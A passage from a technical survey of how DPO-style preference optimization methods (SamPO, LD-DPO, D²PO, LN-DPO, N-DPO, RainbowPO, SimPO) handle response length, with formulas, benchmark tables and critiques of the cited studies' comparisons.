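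SamPO helps most when the chosen response is the shorter one. On Lu and colleagues' set of such pairs, SamPO scored 33.9% on IFEval and 41.7% on GSM8K, compared with 6.0% and 34.5% for DPO. On the pairs with a longer chosen response, the two methods had nearly the same average accuracy, 50.8% for SamPO and 51.0% for DPO.

### LD-DPO: a discount on the end of the longer response

LD-DPO, short for length-desensitized DPO, keeps the first m tokens of both responses in full and discounts whatever follows. Liu and colleagues raise the probability of each later token to the power ρ, a number between 0 and 1. In logarithms, the exponent becomes a multiplier:

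$$\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{m}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})+\rho\sum_{t=m+1}^{|y|}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Applying this to both the trained and the reference model multiplies the log-ratios of the later tokens by ρ. With ρ = 1 the method is ordinary DPO, and with ρ = 0 it excludes all tokens beyond the shorter response's length. The table shows the effect on the example pair, with SamPO for comparison. The fourth column gives the sum of the chosen tokens' weights, so a token with weight 0.5 counts as half a token.

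| Method | Chosen log-ratio counted | Margin Δ | Chosen tokens counted | Weight σ(−Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LD-DPO, ρ = 1 (DPO) | 5 + 1 = 6 | 0.80 | 300 | 0.31 |
| LD-DPO, ρ = 0.5 | 5 + 0.5 = 5.5 | 0.75 | 250 | 0.32 |
| LD-DPO, ρ = 0 | 5 | 0.70 | 200 | 0.33 |
| SamPO, average draw | 4 | 0.60 | 200 | 0.35 |

The formula applies the same discount to all the extra text, whether it is a repeated sentence or a necessary final step, so it cannot detect verbosity. Liu and colleagues nonetheless describe the exponent as separating a "verbosity preference" from the other preferences in that text.

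For each of three model families, the researchers trained both their own SFT model and the developer's chat or instruct model on UltraFeedback. In all six cases, LD-DPO raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and shortened the answers.

| Starting model | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, LD-DPO | Tokens, DPO | Tokens, LD-DPO | Change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B SFT | 6.7% | 10.4% | 266 | 208 | −22% |
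| Llama 2 13B Chat | 25.5% | 28.2% | 487 | 449 | −8% |
| Llama 3 8B SFT | 12.6% | 16.8% | 235 | 144 | −39% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.2% | 44.0% | 393 | 308 | −22% |
| Qwen2 7B SFT | 10.2% | 12.1% | 204 | 155 | −24% |
| Qwen2 7B Instruct | 35.6% | 40.9% | 437 | 356 | −19% |

The paper summarizes these reductions as 10 to 40%. In every case the answers were shorter than those of the starting model, so LD-DPO more than cancelled the growth in length that DPO causes. Scores on MT-Bench rose by 0.07 to 0.24 points out of 10 compared with DPO, and average accuracy on eight reasoning and knowledge tests rose by less than one point. On Arena-Hard, Qwen2 7B Instruct's win rate rose from 23.4% to 31.2%, but the two Llama models' rates changed by less than half a point.

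The comparison somewhat favours LD-DPO. Liu and colleagues tried ten values of ρ from 0.1 to 1.0 and reported the best one for each model, but they ran DPO only with β = 0.1. Some of the smaller gains could come from this selection.

The best ρ ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 for the chat and instruct models and was about 0.1 to 0.2 lower for the SFT models. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, lowering ρ from 1 to 0.5 produced most of the reduction in length. Smaller values shortened answers only a little more and lowered their quality. Liu and colleagues infer from this that the extra text also reflects real preferences.

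To further support their claim that stronger models are less sensitive to length, they measured how much the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities changed when they ignored the part of the longer response that went past the length of the shorter one. For pairs with a longer chosen response, it changed by 19.7 for Llama 2 13B Chat and by 18.4 for Llama 3 8B Instruct. The difference is small, and because these are log-probabilities and not log-ratios, it may only show that Llama 3 found the extra text easier to predict. With only three instruct models, all from different families, the claim has little support.

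Another experiment applied the discount to only one response in each pair. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, DPO's answers averaged 393 tokens. Discounting only the chosen responses reduced this to 352, discounting only the rejected ones to 351, and discounting both to 308.

The result for rejected responses is surprising because a weaker push against long rejected text might be expected to lengthen answers. The pair's weight, σ(−Δ), may explain it. When the rejected response is longer, its extra tokens usually have negative log-ratios, which widen the margin Δ. Discounting those tokens narrows the margin and raises the weight, so the model learns more from the short chosen response.

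### Random tokens or the end of the response

On average, SamPO gives each token of the longer response a weight equal to the shorter response's length divided by the longer response's length. For the pair with 300 and 200 tokens, this weight is 0.67. LD-DPO at ρ = 0.5 discounts the last 100 tokens more than SamPO does, but it keeps the first 200 at full weight.

The two methods differ more when the lengths are further apart. If the responses have 1,000 and 200 tokens, SamPO reduces the weight of every token in the longer response to 0.2. LD-DPO at ρ = 0.5 gives the first 200 tokens full weight and the remaining 800 half weight, so the longer response counts as 600 tokens and the shorter one as 200. LD-DPO scores equal amounts of text only when ρ is 0.

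Whether it is worse to discount the end of the longer response or to drop tokens at random depends on where the two responses differ in quality. A mathematical solution often gives its answer in the last line, and a program can fail because of its last few lines. Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens, and the rejected response has 300 and is sound for the first 200 before making an error. With ρ = 0, LD-DPO lowers the probability of the sound part and ignores the error. With ρ = 0.5, it gives the error half weight, while SamPO includes each token of the error with probability 2/3. If the last 100 tokens only repeat earlier points, however, LD-DPO loses little by discounting them, while SamPO still discards a third of the useful text.

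In general chat data, the better response can usually be identified from the openings. In *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) cut 1,000 pairs of UltraFeedback responses at various points, had a model complete each opening several times and scored the completions with a reward model. The gap in quality between chosen and rejected responses appeared early and grew more slowly as the openings got longer.

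They also cut the longer response in each pair to the length of the shorter one and had a model complete it. They then compared the result with the shorter response. The original ranking held in 91.4% of cases for Zephyr, a Mistral-based model, on UltraFeedback. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, it held in 93.8% and 98.5% of cases on two datasets of the model's own answers. Some of the changes in ranking may reflect poor completions or errors by the reward model.

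Xiao and colleagues' method, POET, trains on the truncated pairs, which is equivalent to LD-DPO with ρ = 0. They prove that comparing openings of equal length leads to the same optimal model as comparing whole responses, but their proof adds the expected value of whatever follows each opening. POET omits this term because it cannot be computed directly, so the theorem does not cover POET as they train it, and the case for truncation depends on the measurements.

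With DPO, truncation raised the length-controlled win rate of the Llama 3 8B SFT model from 16.9% to 28.4% and shortened its answers from 1,644 to 1,403 characters. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the win rate rose from 65.9% to 70.4%, but the Arena-Hard score fell from 36.3% to 29.1%.

Scoring the same number of tokens in both responses does not guarantee shorter answers. When Xiao and colleagues combined truncation with SimPO, which already averages over tokens, the Llama 3 SFT model's answers grew from 1,777 to 1,964 characters. SamPO lengthened Pythia 2.8B's TL;DR summaries from 54 tokens under DPO to 70, but shortened the same model's HH answers from 250 to 113.

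One likely reason is that both methods keep the shorter response's end-of-answer token at full weight. If the shorter response is the rejected one, training makes the model less likely to stop at that point, and the chosen response's tokens around the same position make it more likely to continue. The pair can therefore still teach the model to write more, even if both responses contribute the same number of tokens.

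### Weights that depend on position or content

SamPO and LD-DPO compare the two responses' lengths to decide what to discount, while temporal-decay DPO (D²PO) weights each token only by its position. In *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) multiply the log-ratio of the token at position t, counting from zero, by λᵗ (the paper writes λ as γ). They did this because DPO changes a model's predictions most at the start of a response, and models are already confident about later tokens.

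The best value in their tests was λ = 0.98. The weights of an n-token response then add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\lambda^t=\frac{1-\lambda^n}{1-\lambda}$$

which is 49.1 for 200 tokens and 49.9 for 300, so the two responses in the example count almost equally. The decay is steep, however. Half of the total weight falls on roughly the first 34 tokens, and an error at position 250 has a weight of 0.006.

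The lower total also loosens the constraint on how far training moves the model. Shao and colleagues used β = 0.1 for both DPO and D²PO, so the probabilities of the opening tokens have to change much more under D²PO to reach the same margin. Some of D²PO's advantage may come from this looser constraint rather than from the emphasis on early tokens. Values of λ slightly above 1, which emphasize later tokens, gave worse results than DPO on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

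They also compared several decay schedules on Gemma 2 9B, trained on its own answers. The length-controlled win rate with ordinary DPO was 53.4%.

| Weighting | Length-controlled win rate | Characters, AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Tokens, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential decay | 59.7% | 1,950 | 66.4% | 724 |
| Power-law decay | 57.7% | 2,011 | 71.2% | 823 |
| Opening only | 54.7% | 1,762 | 57.4% | 680 |
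| Linear decay to zero | 54.5% | 1,713 | 59.4% | 661 |

The two schedules that give later tokens no weight produced the shortest answers and the smallest gains. The paper's text says they did worse than DPO, but they scored slightly higher than DPO on both benchmarks in its reported results. Power-law decay, which falls more slowly at late positions, produced the longest answers and the highest Arena-Hard score.

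Shao and colleagues also plotted the loss on 1,000 pairs. Under DPO, the loss was larger when the chosen response was longer than the rejected one, and D²PO reduced this imbalance. A larger loss means a smaller margin, so long chosen responses did not have the overestimated rewards that Lu and colleagues describe. The pattern fits likelihood displacement, in which chosen responses lose probability during training.

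Other methods base the weights on content. Some compare the probabilities that two models give to a token, and others use gradients or distances between the model's internal representations. AttentionPO, which *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* introduced in May 2026, uses the model's attention weights, which determine how strongly each token influences the processing of another. The researchers prompt the reference model to choose the better response and measure the attention from its one-token verdict to each response token. They do this with the responses in both orders and average the results.

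AttentionPO scales its token weights to add up to the number of tokens in the response, as in DPO, so a 300-token response still has 1.5 times the total weight of a 200-token one. Using Llama 3 8B Instruct, the researchers also tested a version without this scaling, in which each response has a total weight of 1, and raised β from 0.005 to 2.0 to compensate. The length-controlled win rate rose from 60.8% to 62.0%, but the raw win rate fell from 58.3% to 55.7%, the MT-Bench score from 7.19 to 6.79 and the Arena-Hard score from 52.1% to 44.6%. The researchers suspect that the unscaled version did worse on those last three measures because it maximizes the average reward per token instead of the total reward.

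## Averaging the DPO reward over tokens

SamPO and LD-DPO compare the lengths of the two responses before deciding how much to discount. A simpler correction divides each response's summed log-ratio by its own number of tokens. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO*, called this LN-DPO, for length-normalized DPO. Meng and colleagues added a similar method to their SimPO study at about the same time. The loss is

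$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LN\text{-}DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\,h_\theta(x,y_w)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\,h_\theta(x,y_l)\right)\right]$$

In LN-DPO, the implicit reward is β times the average log-ratio per token, and the margin is Δ = β(h̄_w − h̄_l). In DPO, each of these averages is also multiplied by the length of its response. LN-DPO averages over tokens, as SimPO does, but keeps the reference model. Ahrabian and colleagues accept that the reference model already offsets some of the effect of length, but point out that the variance of the log-ratio still grows as responses get longer.

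### Rescaling β

For a response of n tokens, multiplying the average by a constant β is the same as multiplying the sum by β/n. If β is 5, the multiplier on the sum is 0.1 for a 50-token response, which is DPO's usual value, but 0.05 for 100 tokens and 0.0125 for 400.

In the earlier pair, the chosen response has 300 tokens and an average log-ratio of 0.02, and the rejected response has 200 tokens and an average of −0.01. With β at 0.1, the DPO margin is 0.8, but the averaged margin is only 0.003. With averaging, the weight σ(−Δ) would stay at about 0.5, so training would keep updating the model on pairs it had already learned. Raising β to 5 gives an averaged margin of 0.15, and matching the DPO margin of 0.8 would take a β of about 27.

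No single β matches DPO on every response. For responses of average length, DPO's default β of 0.1 is equivalent to about 4 on TL;DR, 8 on HH and 30 on UltraFeedback. A β of 5 therefore constrains the model much less on UltraFeedback than DPO's default does, even though 5 is 50 times larger than 0.1.

### What happens to the gradient

The gradient of the averaged loss is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LN\text{-}DPO}}=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(-\Delta)\left(\frac{1}{|y_w|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y_l|}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\right)\right]$$

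With averaging at β = 5, each token has a coefficient of 0.05 in a 100-token response and 0.0125 in a 400-token response, so the coefficients add up to 5 in both cases before the weight σ(−Δ) scales them. In DPO at β = 0.1, every token has a coefficient of 0.1, so the totals are 10 and 40. Averaging removes the advantage that a long response has in DPO from contributing more terms.

In *RainbowPO*, a study of which additions to DPO help, Zhao, Winata and colleagues (2025) attribute the method's effect on verbosity to this discount. But the discount does not inherently favour brevity. In a pair with responses of 100 and 400 tokens, each token of the short response, including the one that ends the answer, has four times the coefficient of a token in the long response. The model therefore gets a strong push to stop early if the short response is the chosen one, and an equally strong push not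 to stop there if it is the rejected one.

Zhao and colleagues also state that maximizing the averaged reward is equivalent to maximizing a length-penalized reward, r − α|y|, for some α that may depend on the prompt. This is true of the single best response, because if α is the highest average reward for a prompt, the response that achieves it also maximizes r − α|y|. But a preference loss depends on the difference between two responses' rewards, and the two formulas can give different values for that difference. If two responses of different lengths both average half the maximum, averaging scores them equally, but the length penalty scores the longer one lower.

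### The policy that fits the averaged loss

Averaging changes DPO's ideal solution, the reference model's distribution multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled. The derivation below does not come from a published paper. It assumes that

- the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with some reward r(x, y);
- comparisons link all the possible responses to a prompt;
- the model is flexible enough to reproduce every preference probability;
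- responses have a maximum length.

An exact fit then requires that the difference between two averaged implicit rewards equal the difference between the true rewards. This is possible for every pair only if the two kinds of reward differ by a constant c that depends on the prompt alone:

$$\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=r(x,y)+c(x)$$

Solving for the policy gives

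$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{|y|\,\big(r(x,y)+c(x)\big)}{\beta}\right)$$

The constant c makes the probabilities add up to one. In DPO, the corresponding constant changes every response's probability by the same factor, so it doesn't affect their relative probabilities. With averaging, the constant's effect grows with length. Responses with a reward above −c gain probability and those below it lose probability, and both changes are larger for longer responses.

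With β = 5 and r + c = 0.05, a 100-token response becomes e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as likely as under the reference model, and a 400-token response becomes e⁴ ≈ 55 times as likely. With r + c = −0.05, the factors are 0.37 and 0.02. The fitted policy also solves the original RLHF problem with the reward replaced by |y|(r + c), which multiplies quality by length.

This can lengthen answers even when the labels don't depend on length. Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, a good and a bad one at each of two lengths, and the reference model gives each a probability of 25%. The good ones have a reward of 0.05 and the bad ones −0.05, so labellers prefer a good one to a bad one 52.5% of the time. Solving for c gives −0.038.

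| Response | Reference model | DPO, β = 0.1 | Averaged loss, β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 100 tokens | 25% | 37% | 32% |
| Bad, 100 tokens | 25% | 13% | 4% |
| Good, 400 tokens | 25% | 37% | 64% |
| Bad, 400 tokens | 25% | 13% | 0.02% |
| Average length | 250 | 250 | 292 |

DPO leaves the average length unchanged because the reward does not depend on length. The averaged loss nearly eliminates the bad long response but moves even more probability to the good long one.

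Averaging also does not remove a preference for length from the labels. If labellers favour longer answers, r is higher for those answers, and the fitted policy reproduces this preference and multiplies it by length.

If the gradients of a response's tokens are similar in size and neither reinforce nor cancel one another, the first DPO step on a chosen response changes its log-probability in proportion to its length, while the first step under the averaged loss changes it by the same amount at every length. An exact fit would reverse this pattern, with DPO treating all lengths alike and the averaged loss moving long responses most. Real training stops far short of an exact fit, which may be why averaging often shortens answers in practice.

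The closest published analysis is in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, which derives a token-weighted loss from a version of the RLHF objective. The paper scales its weights to add up to the number of tokens, so equal weights give back DPO's ordinary sum. Its length-normalized variant drops that scaling, and with equal weights the penalty for leaving the reference model then becomes the average log-ratio per token. The paper calls its solution near-optimal, because weighted log-probabilities do not generally correspond to a proper probability distribution. With this averaged penalty, the exact optimum is

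$$\pi(y\mid x)=\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\left(\frac{|y|\,\big(r(x,y)-\mu(x)\big)}{\beta}-1\right)$$

where μ(x) again makes the probabilities add up to one. Length multiplies the reward in this solution too. An averaged penalty charges a 400-token response a quarter as much as a 100-token one for the same total log-ratio, so moving away from the reference model is cheaper on long responses.

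### A justification from biased annotation

Malladi (2024), in *The Hidden Infinity in Preference Learning*, a blog post, reached a normalized loss from an assumption about the labels. Language models often annotate preference data, and the rewards they assign tend to grow with length. The post therefore writes the annotator's reward as

$$r_{\mathrm{LM}}(x,y)=|y|\,r^{*}(x,y)$$

where r\* is the reward per token, with the effect of length removed. The trained model should pursue r\*, so Malladi sets r\* equal to the model's average log-probability, log π(y|x)/|y|. Using r\* in place of the reward in the Bradley–Terry formula then gives

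$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log\sigma\big(a_\theta(x,y_w)-a_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big],\qquad a_\theta(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

This loss has no reference model, so it is closer to SimPO than to LN-DPO. Malladi calls the derivation hand-wavy, says it worked backwards from the idea of length normalization, and warns that r\* may not follow the Bradley–Terry model.

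That warning is serious because the labels come from r_LM, but the loss treats them as if they came from r\*. Suppose two responses have the same r\* of 0.01 and lengths of 100 and 400 tokens. The annotator's rewards are 1 and 4, so it prefers the longer response 95% of the time. Fitting the loss to those labels would make the longer response's average log-probability 3 higher than the shorter one's, although the two should be equal.

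Using r_LM in the formula would match how the labels were produced. But r_LM is |y| times log π(y|x)/|y|, so the lengths cancel, leaving the ordinary summed log-probabilities. Length-biased annotation may still be a good practical reason to try averaging, but averaging does not follow from this argument.

Malladi also observes that the normalized loss requires a much larger rise in the chosen response's probability than an unnormalized loss does. The same is true of the fitted policy for LN-DPO, since a response's total log-ratio must grow with its length to reach a given reward.

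### LN-DPO on safety and helpfulness data

Ahrabian and colleagues trained Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium on SafeRLHF, a dataset of preference pairs about safety and helpfulness. They tested it on prompts from HH and scored the answers with a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. For each method they searched over β, the learning rate and the number of epochs, using about 86,000 GPU-hours in total.

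The best DPO model's answers averaged 119.8 tokens. The best LN-DPO model's answers were 15.9% shorter, at about 101 tokens, and scored 0.3% higher on average. Its KL divergence from the supervised model was 26% lower. In a direct comparison, LN-DPO won on 49.5% of prompts and DPO on 49.0%. Averaging therefore shortened answers without measurably changing their quality. The researchers capped answers at 256 tokens, so the very long answers that DPO sometimes produces could not appear in the experiment.

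They also concluded that LN-DPO is less sensitive to its settings. Its average score over the whole search was higher, while DPO's scores fell sharply from the best run to the run at the 75th percentile. The ranges they searched may explain part of this difference. They tried β from 0.01 to 0.5 for DPO and from 1.0 to 3.5 for LN-DPO. On a 100-token response, the LN-DPO range is equivalent to 0.01 to 0.035 in standard DPO, so four of the five DPO values constrained the model more tightly than any of the LN-DPO values. They report that many DPO runs failed to learn beyond the supervised model, which a very strict constraint would cause.

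The gain in brevity was less robust. Among the best quarter of settings for each method, LN-DPO produced more very long answers than DPO.

### RainbowPO's tests of separate components

Zhao and colleagues added six modifications to DPO one at a time. They sampled five answers from Llama 3 8B Instruct for each UltraFeedback prompt, used a reward model to pick the best and the worst, and trained for three epochs. They measured raw and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 with two judges, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B.

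Length normalization helped most, raising the four win rates by an average of 1.8 points. None of the other five modifications, which included a target margin and a different loss function, gained more than 0.2 points. Normalization also shortened answers from 2,169 to 1,942 characters. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, it raised the length-controlled win rate from 41.9% to 44.3% and left the raw win rate at about 42%.

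A stronger baseline removes most of the quality gain. The paper also reports a DPO model with further tuning, which reached a length-controlled rate of 43.7% and a raw rate of 43.9%. The normalized model beats it by only 0.6 points on the length-controlled rate, less than the reported standard error of about 0.75, and has a lower raw rate. Its answers are still 15% shorter, almost the same reduction as on the safety data.

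Normalization mattered more when combined with RainbowPO's two other changes, a modified reference and a weight for each pair that depends on the model's uncertainty. The full method reached a length-controlled win rate of 51.7%. Removing normalization lowered this to 45.7% and lengthened answers from 1,878 to 2,108 characters. Removing one of the other two changes instead lowered the rate by 1.1 or 3.1 points, depending on the change.

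The researchers changed β from 0.01 to 10 when they added normalization. They write that they kept the learning rate fixed, but they list 3 × 10⁻⁷ for DPO and 10⁻⁶ for the normalized version. The learning rate could therefore account for some of the difference in results.

### Normalization with a limit on lost probability

In Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, averaging is part of a remedy for likelihood displacement, the fall in probability of both responses during training. Their method, N-DPO, adds a penalty to the length-normalized DPO loss:

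$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\bar\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)+\bar\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)^2,\qquad \bar\pi(y\mid x)=\pi(y\mid x)^{1/|y|}$$

The penalty is zero when the sum of the two normalized probabilities is the same as under the reference model. Without the exponent 1/|y|, the shorter response would usually make up most of the sum.

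They trained three models on UltraFeedback. On AlpacaEval 2, N-DPO's length-controlled win rate was higher than DPO's for all three: 25.5% against 23.7% for Mistral 7B Instruct, 25.0% against 21.7% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and 9.9% against 9.0% for OLMo 7B SFT. The paper describes the Llama result as a relative increase of over 20%, but these figures give 15%. Average accuracy on seven knowledge and reasoning tests was also higher with N-DPO than with DPO. For Llama, it rose by 3.0 points with N-DPO and fell by 3.3 points with DPO.

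These results combine normalization with the penalty. To separate them, Im and colleagues set λ to zero, which leaves plain length-normalized DPO.

| Starting model | Length-controlled win rate, λ = 0 | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 20.2% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 28.5% | 29.4% |
| OLMo 7B SFT | 7.3% | 8.0% |

The penalty adds between 0.7 and 1.9 points. How much normalization contributes by itself is unclear. The N-DPO scores in this test differ from those in the main comparison by up to 4.4 points, so comparing the λ = 0 scores with the main DPO scores would be unreliable. The paper also reports no answer lengths, so its results don't show whether either change made answers shorter.

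Its analysis of individual tokens shows that a few unusual tokens can still determine the reward of a short response, even after averaging. After DPO, most tokens in Llama's training responses had log-ratios between −2.5 and 2.5, but the lowest in a response was often around −10. At β = 5, one token at −10 lowers the averaged reward of a 100-token response by 0.5 and that of a 400-token response by 0.125.

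### The ablation that favoured summing

The least favourable result comes from the May 2026 ablation in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, where normalizing the attention-weighted loss lowered scores on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. The normalized version was about level with ordinary DPO on MT-Bench, where DPO scored 6.73, and nine points behind it on Arena-Hard, where DPO scored 54.0%.

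A badly scaled β is unlikely to be the cause. The researchers' training responses averaged about 360 tokens, and at that length their original β is equivalent to 1.8, close to the 2.0 they used. But they do not describe searching for the best value. The experiment also concerns attention-weighted tokens, so it is only indirect evidence about plain LN-DPO.

The table compares the β values in all four studies. The last column shows the β for averages divided by a typical response length, which makes it comparable with the β for sums. Typical lengths are about 100 tokens for the safety data, 300 for UltraFeedback and 360 for Llama 3's own answers.

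| Study | Model | β on sums | β on averages | Equivalent on sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahrabian and colleagues, range searched | Phi-3 Medium | 0.01–0.5 | 1.0–3.5 | 0.01–0.035 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.01 | 10 | 0.028 |
| Im and colleagues, N-DPO | Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.03 | 1.0 | 0.003 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.01 | 3.0 | 0.010 |
| | OLMo 7B SFT | 0.03 | 3.0 | 0.010 |
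| *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* | Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.005 | 2.0 | 0.006 |

The first three studies searched for a new β, which makes them fairer tests than switching from sums to averages with β unchanged, but the resulting constraints differ in strength. In the RainbowPO experiment, the normalized loss was almost three times as strict as DPO on a typical response. Since a larger β shortens answers in ordinary DPO, the stricter constraint may explain some of the reduction in length in that experiment.

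Im and colleagues also tuned the learning rate, and the best rate for N-DPO was about three times DPO's on every model. It was the highest rate they tried, so N-DPO might have done better with a higher one. They selected all settings by win rate on the original AlpacaEval, which does not control for length.

### Use in training recipes

The Allen Institute for AI used length-normalized DPO (LN-DPO) to train its Tülu 3 models in 2024. Some researchers now treat it as the default. In *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, "DPO" means LN-DPO unless the text states otherwise. The paper justifies this by citing Ahrabian and colleagues as showing that LN-DPO is superior, but the best DPO and LN-DPO models in that study performed about equally well.

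A more recent example is *Limite 1B* (2026), the report on a one-billion-parameter model for mathematics from the company Paradigma. After training the model to imitate a larger one, the developers ran a short stage of length-normalized DPO with β = 5, using 140 updates of 128 pairs each. The chosen responses came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, both including the reasoning. Responses could run to tens of thousands of tokens. For a 10,000-token response, a β of 5 is equivalent to 0.0005 in standard DPO, which sums the reward over tokens instead of averaging it.

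The developers averaged the reward so that training would favour neither shorter nor longer responses. The model's answers still got longer on all seven of their mathematics tests, by 19% to 59%. On the 2026 AIME, an American school competition, the average answer grew from 24,219 to 32,800 tokens.

The effect on accuracy depended on the token limit per answer. With a limit of about 61,000 tokens, accuracy rose on three tests and fell on four. With a limit of about 127,000, it rose on all seven, by 4 to 9 points. Some of the added text was evidently useful reasoning that the lower limit had cut off.

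Much of the added length was also avoidable. The next training stage, reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, shortened responses by 35% to 48%, while accuracy at the higher limit stayed within three points on every test. The developers did not train a version with ordinary DPO, which sums the reward over tokens. The preference pairs, rather than averaging, may therefore have caused the added length, and summing might have lengthened the answers even more.

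## SimPO: average log-probability without a reference model

SimPO drops the reference model that length-normalized DPO keeps. Its implicit reward is β times the average log-probability of the response's tokens under the trained model. Meng and colleagues made this change because a reference model uses memory and computing time, and because DPO's reward can rank responses differently from the likelihoods that the model uses to generate text. After DPO training on UltraFeedback, the rejected response had a higher average log-probability than the chosen one in almost half of the training pairs that DPO's implicit reward ranked correctly.

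The argument about generation is only partly convincing. Beam search, which keeps several candidate texts at once, commonly ranks them by average log-probability. But in Meng and colleagues' main tests, the models either sampled their answers or took the most likely token at each step, and neither method compares whole responses.

In one setup, SimPO cut training time by about 20% and peak memory by about 10% compared with a standard implementation of DPO. DPO can match the memory saving if the developer runs the reference model separately.

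### From the DPO reward to the SimPO loss

Removing the reference model from DPO's reward leaves β log π_θ(y|x), which sums log-probabilities over tokens and so puts long responses at a disadvantage. Suppose a chosen response has 300 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.9, and a rejected response has 200 tokens with an average of −1.0. The chosen response is more likely per token, but its sum is −270, lower than the rejected response's −200. If the rejected response's sum stayed fixed, training would have to raise the chosen response's average above −0.67 to rank it first. Meng and colleagues warn that overcompensating for length in this way can make the model degenerate.

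Summing log-probabilities also distorts which pairs the model learns from. The table gives the weight σ(−Δ) at the start of training for the pair above and for one with the lengths swapped. In both pairs, the average log-probability is −0.9 for the chosen response and −1.0 for the rejected one.

| Reward | Chosen 300 tokens, rejected 200 | Chosen 200 tokens, rejected 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, β = 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
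| Sum, β = 0.1 | 0.999 | 0.000006 |
| Sum, β = 2 | 1 | practically 0 |
| Average, β = 2 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Unless β is very small, a model trained on summed log-probability starts by learning almost entirely from pairs in which the chosen response is longer. DPO doesn't have this problem at the start of training because all its margins are zero then.

SimPO divides each sum by the response's length and then subtracts a target margin γ:

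$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SimPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

With β = 2, the rewards in the first pair are −1.8 and −2.0, so the margin Δ is 0.2. If γ is 1, the expression inside the sigmoid is −0.8, the loss is 1.17, and the pair's weight is 0.69. Suppose training then raises the chosen response's average log-probability to −0.7 and lowers the rejected one's to −1.4. The margin grows to 1.4, the loss falls to 0.51, and the weight falls to 0.40. If γ were 0, the weight would be 0.20, so the target margin keeps the model learning from pairs it already ranks correctly.

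SimPO with γ = 0 is the same as length-normalized DPO with a uniform reference model. Every response has the same average log-probability under that reference, so the reference terms cancel out of the margin. γ is therefore a separate addition and does not come from the reference, contrary to *AlphaDPO*'s derivation.

Two earlier methods, RRHF and ORPO, also used averaged likelihoods without a reference model. RRHF compares the average log-probabilities of the two responses but stops pushing them apart once the chosen response has the higher average. ORPO turns each average into a probability p and compares the odds p/(1 − p). Both methods also include a supervised term, absent from SimPO, that raises the likelihood of the chosen response. Zhao and colleagues describe SimPO as adopting ORPO's length normalization and adding a constant margin.

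### The target margin

The margin Δ reaches γ when the two average log-probabilities differ by γ/β, so values of γ are comparable only after division by β. The table shows the settings that Meng and colleagues chose for Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. "Base" models had received only supervised fine-tuning on public data, and "Instruct" models were the developers' own releases. The last column gives the ratio between the geometric mean token probabilities of the two responses when Δ equals γ.

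| Setup | β | γ | γ/β | Ratio of token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 2.5 | 0.3 | 0.12 | 1.1 |
| Llama-3-Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.56 | 1.8 |

A small gap in log-probability per token can add up to a large one over a whole response. For two 300-token responses, a gap of 0.8 per token amounts to 240 in total.

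Setting γ to zero lowered the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 21.5% to 16.8% for Mistral-Base, which had used the largest γ, and from 32.1% to 30.9% for Mistral-Instruct, which had used the smallest. Raising γ steadily improved reward accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen response has the higher reward, but the win rate rose and then fell. Reward accuracy alone is therefore a poor guide for choosing γ. A larger γ also lowered the average log-probability of the chosen responses, and Meng and colleagues warn that too large a value can make the model degenerate.

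### The ablation of length normalization

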